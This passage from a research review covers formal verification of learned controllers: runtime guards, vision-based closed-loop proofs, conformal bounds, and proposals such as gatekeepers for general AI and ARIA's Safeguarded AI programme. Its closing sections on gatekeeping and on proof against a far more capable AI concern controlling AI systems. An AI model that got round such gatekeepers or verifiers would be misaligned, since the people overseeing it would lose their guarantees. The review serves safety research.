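The library in the last column contains only paths that passed the check, while the other columns include everything the planner proposed, so the last column isn't directly comparable with the others. Tracking alone removed about three quarters of the diffusion planner's failures. For the vision-language model, nearly all of the improvement came from rejecting bad paths.

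The capability lost here is variety, since the robot follows a stored path that may differ from the one the planner has just proposed. Nath and colleagues show that this difference shrinks as the library grows. If a fraction p of the planner's paths are close enough to the new one, a library of C sampled paths will contain one of them with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵖᶜ. With p at 5 per cent, 60 samples give a chance of at least 95 per cent. The result assumes no disturbances and a tracker that can safely follow all the nearby paths.

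Verification took about two minutes for the planar drone and 36 minutes for a drone with twelve state variables, so neither drone can wait for a new proof in flight. If an obstacle moves, software can recheck stored sets against the new layout in about an eighth of a second, but this helps only if some stored path is still clear.

### What the guard needs

A guard needs a plant model, though the model can be much simpler than the real system. Krasowski and colleagues require it to be *conformant*, meaning that its range of predicted behaviour includes everything the real system might do. If the real system does something outside that range, the guarantee no longer holds.

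The guard also needs a known set of safe states and a trustworthy estimate of the current state. Suppose the braking car's sensors can be wrong by 1 m/s in speed and one metre in distance. The guard must then assume a speed of 21 m/s and an obstacle one metre closer, which raises the handover distance from 42 metres to 47.2. If a camera misses the obstacle, the guard never intervenes. A proof about the whole car would therefore have to cover the perception system too, which may also be a large network.

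Finally, a recovery action must exist, and the guard must find and apply it in time. Sha adds that faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt or delay the guard. In traffic there may be no recovery action, because another driver can cause a collision that the guard cannot prevent, so engineers often settle for a weaker requirement, such as that the car is never legally at fault.

### Does guarding avoid the capability cost?

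The case for guarding is that the capable controller can keep its size, steepness and training. Hobbs and colleagues point out that the safety proof gets no harder as that controller grows more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they replace the controller. When the guard is permissive and present during training, the measured loss in return has been small or absent.

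The main objection is that a cautious guard can keep the capable controller from using its full abilities. Somebody still has to prove that the backup works, and that proof has the same limits as any other. Certified regions can be very small, as with the lidar-guided drone described earlier. A Simplex guard built on that drone's certificate would take over whenever the drone left the region, even if the capable controller could still fly well a long way outside it. Krasowski and colleagues warn that, in the extreme, an overcautious guard would permit only trivially safe behaviour, such as standing at the side of the road forever.

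A guard also enforces only what its designer can write as a condition on states and actions. Sha mentions pumps that let hospital patients give themselves potentially lethal painkillers. A guard can cap the dose, but the cap doesn't ensure that the patient gets enough relief. Likewise, the proofs for the generative planners cover obstacles and a goal region with known coordinates. They don't establish that a vision-language model has interpreted its instructions correctly.

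How much capability a guard preserves probably depends most on whether the plant has a simple safe state to fall back on. For a car on an empty road or a wheeled robot, that state is standing still, so a short proof about braking is enough to guard a controller of any size. An aircraft in flight or a robot in mid-stride can't safely stop, so its backup controller must be able to fly or balance. The more the backup has to do, the closer verifying it comes to the original problem of verifying the learned controller.

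## Do these findings carry over to vision systems and large AI models?

Every closed-loop proof described so far relies on equations for the plant, a known link between the plant's state and the network's input, a network small enough to bound, and a written requirement. A controller that steers by camera lacks the known link between state and input, and a general-purpose language model usually lacks all four.

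### Proofs through an image generator

The picture a camera takes from 20 metres behind a parked car depends on the weather, the light and the car's colour, so no equation can give it from the distance alone. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues point out that there is no established way to describe mathematically the images a system might receive in the real world. Without such a description, a verifier has no defined set of inputs to bound.

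Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, replaced the camera with a second neural network. This generator g takes the state s and a few extra numbers z, the *latent variables*, which stand for everything else that can change the picture. The controller π acts on the generated image, so the command is

c = π(g(s, z)).

The joined network has a handful of inputs instead of one per pixel, so existing closed-loop methods can analyse it. In the test, an aircraft taxis along a runway using images from a wing camera, reduced to 8 by 16 pixels. The network's inputs are two state variables and two latent variables. Katz and colleagues divided the state space into 16,384 cells and bounded the steering command in each. They proved that the aircraft stays on the runway if it starts there with a reasonably small heading error,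 and that it settles near the centre within 16 seconds.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues trained the generator on 10,000 simulator images from one 200-metre stretch of runway. To check its coverage, they computed how far each training image is from the nearest image it can generate. This check revealed a generator that left out the dashes of the centreline, but it can't reveal that a generator fails to draw wet tarmac if none of the training images show it.

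Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, moved to a car that must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle. The state is still only distance and speed, but the images have 32 by 32 pixels and the controller acts 20 times a second. Analysing one step at a time could not prove any grid cell safe, even for a slow car almost 60 metres away. At 0.3 metres per second, the car moves 1.5 centimetres in a step. But the cells are 60 centimetres long and the analysis marks the whole next cell as reachable, so it allows the car to advance a full cell at every step until it crashes. Joining three steps into one large network reduced this error enough to prove 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe.

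Slowing the controller from 20 decisions a second to ten also cut the share of undecided cells from 38.7 to 7.4 per cent, and slowing it to five cut the share to 3.5 per cent. The slower controllers braked slightly worse, with 1.7 and 4.4 per cent more unsafe cells in simulation. A designer might have accepted that loss to get a proof, but *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) later used a better tool to settle every cell at the full 20 decisions a second. Most of the improvement came from adding an analysis that works backwards from the crash.

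| Camera model | Verifier | Cells proved safe | Cells with a crash | Undecided | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey-scale generator | Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Grey-scale generator | Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| Colour world model | Akinwande and colleagues | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The *world model* in the last row is a generator whose latent variables are physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of conditions. In the grey-scale generator, each latent variable runs from −0.01 to 0.01, and nobody can tell what weather that range includes. The world model has 29,000 parameters, compared with 3.86 million in the earlier colour generator, and reproduces unseen frames more accurately, so designing the camera model for verification did not reduce its accuracy.

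Designing the controller for verification also helped in a vision system. For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the part that estimates distance from the image. The original uses attention, the mechanism behind language models, and has 1.73 million parameters and an average error of 17 centimetres. The convolutional replacement has 98,000 parameters and an average error of 38 centimetres. In about ten GPU-hours, the tool verified 10 cells with the original and 120 with the replacement. A small attention network was no more accurate than the convolutional one, so the loss of accuracy probably comes from the smaller size. The extra 21 centimetres of error hardly matters when a car is braking from 30 metres away, but it would matter when parking.

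Other researchers model the camera differently. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, drop the latent variables, so each state produces exactly one image. This tightened the bounds by a factor of 1.9 to 69, but the proof then doesn't cover changes in lighting. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) derives bounds on each pixel from the scene's geometry. That works for a simulated cart and pole, where the objects and their shapes are known, but would be much harder on a street.

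None of the learned camera models has a proven limit on how far it differs from a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues say this about their own model, which they trained and tested only on simulated frames.

### Where proof gives way to probability

A designer can avoid modelling the camera by accepting a statistical guarantee. In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) train several small networks to imitate an image-based controller using only the state, such as positions and speeds. They compute reachable sets for the small networks, then widen them to allow for disagreement with the original controller. Xiang and Shao's earlier method could compute a guaranteed limit on the disagreement because both of its networks took the same inputs. Here the inputs differ, so the limit has to be estimated from samples.

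The sampling method is *conformal prediction*. Run both controllers from k random starting states, record the largest distance between each pair of trajectories, and sort these distances. For a failure probability α, the limit is the value in position

r = (k + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

With 60 runs and α = 0.05, r is 58, so the disagreement from a new random start has at least a 95 per cent chance of being no larger than the 58th smallest value.

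The paper states a stronger theorem than this, that the whole reachable set of the image-based controller lies inside the widened set with 95 per cent probability. But the sampling argument covers only one random start. If the controller goes badly wrong from one start in a hundred, the 58th value will usually come from a normal run, so the widened set will usually leave out the bad trajectories, even though the statement about a single random start is still true. A safety proof for an aircraft is supposed to cover such rare failures.

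The method verified 72 to 79 per cent of the cells that were safe in simulation on three standard tasks with two or four state variables. On one of them, a car that must climb a hill, about 2 per cent of the cells it classified as safe were unsafe in simulation. That is within the method's stated limit of 5 per cent, but a sound verifier would have made no such errors. The method does not change the image-based controller, so it does not reduce performance.

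In *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025) keep the worst-case reasoning and confine the statistics to the assumption that the vision network's estimate is the true state plus an error e of limited size. Their method works backwards from failure on a grid of states, letting the error take its most harmful value at every moment. For the taxiing aircraft, with three state variables and a 20-second horizon, each calculation took at most two seconds.

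The limit on e comes from test images. Lin and colleagues verified one starting position on the centreline with a limit that contained 99.68 per cent of the observed errors. When the limit contained 99.7 per cent, the same controller was unsafe, but changing its two steering gains made it safe again. The theorem does not cover errors beyond the limit. If the aircraft used 20 images with independent errors, the chance that at least one error exceeded the limit would be 1 − 0.9968²⁰, or about 6 per cent, though one large error would not necessarily cause a failure.

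For a rover that estimates its position in the dark, a worst-case backward calculation still found many unsafe states that 10,000 random runs from each grid state missed. Lin and colleagues also used the calculation to find how long the rover can safely drive before it must turn on its headlights, which use a lot of energy. The grid limits the method to a few state variables.

*Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) builds a guarantee by combining a probabilistic safety result for a model of the system with a probabilistic check of how well that model fits the place where the system will operate.

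### The gap in size

The car-following controller described at the start has about 1,800 parameters (weights and biases). The colour braking loop has about 250,000 across the world model, the convolutional network and the layers that choose the braking force. OpenVLA, an open robot policy from 2024 that follows written instructions, has 7 billion, roughly 28,000 times as many as the braking loop. Kimi K2, an open language model from 2025, has a trillion, roughly 4 million times as many as the braking loop.

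Computing time alone might not rule out verifying the robot policy. If the 550 GPU-hours grew in proportion to model size, the same braking grid would take about 15 million GPU-hours, which a large AI company could afford. A more likely obstacle is that the bounds would become useless, as they did for the much smaller motion planner that Nath and colleagues tried to bound.

Normalisation also makes language models harder to verify. They generally divide by a quantity that depends on the input, and verifiers bound such divisions loosely. Akinwande and colleagues instead normalise signals inside the world model with a fixed linear formula. A large model designed for verification would probably have to alter or give up standard normalisation as well as attention.

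### No plant model and no formal requirement

A closed-loop proof needs both bounds on the network's outputs and a plant model, meaning equations for what those outputs cause. A verifier could bound the outputs of a chatbot shrunk to 1,800 parameters, but nobody has equations for what happens when a person acts on its reply or when it runs a command on somebody else's server. For an insulin pump with a billion-parameter controller, engineers can write equations and limits for blood sugar, but they can't bound the network's outputs.

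Stating the requirement precisely is another obstacle. "Never closer than ten metres" defines a set of states, but "never help someone commit a crime" doesn't, because the same paragraph about locks may help a burglar or a locksmith. The set of inputs is also hard to specify. Cai and colleagues already had trouble defining "all images with a car five metres ahead", and "all requests from a person in distress" is much harder to define.

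Some requirements on a language model are formal, such as never calling a program outside an approved list. A guard of the kind described earlier can enforce that rule without any proof about the model. Such rules cover only a small part of what people mean by a safe assistant.

### The guaranteed safe AI proposal

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose to supply the missing parts. Their definition requires a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components:

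- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings;
- a *safety specification*, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a *verifier*, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or gives a sound upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The world model only has to include the future effects that matter to the specification, and it should over-approximate them where feasible. It plays the same role as the plant model in a closed-loop proof, but the plant is much larger.

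A system can meet this definition without a proof of bounds on a trillion-parameter network. In a "gatekeeper" arrangement, the large model proposes a plan or a program, which takes effect only if it passes verification. This applies the idea of a guard to general AI and has the same weakness, since the guarantee is only as good as the environment model and the requirement used in verification.

Andrew Dickson disputes that point in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that proofs concern symbols, and that the most worrying threats, such as engineered diseases or the manipulation of people, involve systems too complex to model accurately. He adds that even a perfect model would need measurements of the present state of the world that nobody can collect. Supporters can answer that an over-approximation only has to be wide enough, not accurate, and that a limit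 on probability may suffice.

For now, the camera results support Dickson's view. The braking problem has only two state variables, one obstacle and a simulated road, yet researchers still can't prove that their model of the images covers every image the camera could produce. An over-approximation of human biology or politics broad enough to be sure of containing the truth might also include so many other possibilities that no useful plan would pass verification. The proposal looks much stronger for power grids, supply chains and software, where engineers already have models they trust.

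### Safeguarded AI in 2026

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up a £59 million programme to demonstrate such guarantees, with Dalrymple as its first director. ARIA planned to have AI systems run physical operations, such as balancing an energy grid, under quantitative guarantees, and to use these demonstrations to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

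ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple writes that he stopped choosing a team to develop specialised machine learning because he expected ordinary AI models to gain most of the needed skills soon anyway. Ammann, who has succeeded him as director, reports in *Safeguarded AI* (2026) that the £18 million for that work now goes to software tools for modelling and proof. She adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a planned second round of physical applications will not go ahead, but the first-round projects will finish.

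ARIA's new focus is cybersecurity. It is offering £20 million to teams that use AI to build software and prove it secure, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each team that builds a product. The programme ends in late 2027. Neither director attributes the change to a failed attempt to verify a controller. But ARIA has postponed the experiment that would have tested most directly whether guarantees can extend from pendulums to a power grid.

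Ammann writes that a closed-form proof of a neural network's ability to keep a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She recommends learned certificates, which she expects to be much easier to check than to find. The certificates discussed earlier support this only for small systems. The verifier for the lidar drone had to examine 2.7 billion cells for a system with eight state variables, and a power grid has thousands. Certifying parts of the grid separately and combining the results into one proof might avoid that growth in computation, and ARIA is funding theory of this kind.

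### Shorter proofs from understanding the network

Most verifiers do not use information about how a network does its job. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) asked whether such information makes a proof shorter. They studied small transformers, the type of network used in language models. Each transformer reads a few whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest.

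For four numbers, there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works. The researchers had worked out that the network attends most to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof built on this only has to consider the largest number, the last number and one competing number at a time, in the worst-case arrangement. That leaves roughly 64³, or 262,144, cases.

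They wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained networks. Shorter proofs needed more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful account of the mechanism gave a tighter bound on accuracy. The shortest proofs gave much weaker bounds because the real weights never match the idealized mechanism exactly. Each small deviation looks like noise, so the proof has to assume the worst about it, and these allowances add up from one part of the network to the next. In reachability tools, similar allowances add up from one control step to the next.

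Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks*, applied the approach to networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran three times faster than checking every input, and guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks they trained. The saving is modest, but the networks have only 14,400 possible inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces has 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 pieces. Checking them all is impossible, so a proof would have to use some kind of structure.

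These results suggest that designers could also make networks verifiable by training them to have mechanisms clean enough to support a short proof. Nobody has shown how much capability a capable language model would lose if it were trained this way. Designers would also still need to state the requirement to be proved. Researchers chose the task "output the largest number" partly because its requirement is easy to state.

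### What AI-written proofs change

In 2026 AI systems produced computer-checked proofs of major theorems. A small trusted program checks each step, so nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the proof. ARIA hopes AI can produce such proofs for software too. Engineers have already proved the correctness of seL4, the core of an operating system, and verified components of this kind withstood sustained attacks on a crewed helicopter. Such proofs took too much labour for most projects, but AI may reduce the work required.

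No AI-written proof of this kind appears to have guaranteed the behaviour of a large trained network. A proof about ordinary software can follow the structure its programmer gave it, but training produces millions of numbers with no explanation attached. Even a better author can't always write a shorter proof, because unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, some networks have true properties that no short proof can establish.

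AI could still make several tasks from earlier sections easier. VerSAILLE needs a proof, now written by hand, that a range of actions is safe for the plant, and an AI system could write it. AI could also prove that a verifier's code is free of the bugs that *SoundnessBench* tests for, propose certificates, or work out the mechanism that a compact proof needs. In each case a sound checker would reject a wrong answer, but it wouldn't detect a wrong requirement. Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as proofs get easier to produce, and people will have to review those carefully.

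### Should advanced AI consist of verifiable parts?

In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argue that verification should extend to advanced AI. They see proof as the only method that would still work against an AI far more intelligent than its makers, since no amount of intelligence can make a false theorem true. They suggest using neural networks to discover knowledge and algorithms, then rewriting these as ordinary code that comes with a proof. AI has since become better at writing proofs, which makes part of their plan more realistic.

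One argument against a rule permitting only verified parts is that it would exclude most of what people now use language models for, since nobody has turned a language model's abilities into ordinary code or written a specification for good advice or a fair summary. Dickson's objection also applies, because a system of verified parts can still do harm in ways that its world model leaves out. And if only some developers accepted the rule, the most capable systems would probably be unverified.

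The two sides disagree less about AI that designs things than about AI that acts. An unverified model can design a controller or write a program together with its proof, and the operator then runs only the verified result. Verification doesn't limit how capable the large model can be, because that model isn't part of the running system. This approach works for a firewall or a braking system, but not for a conversation, where the unverified model's own words are the product.
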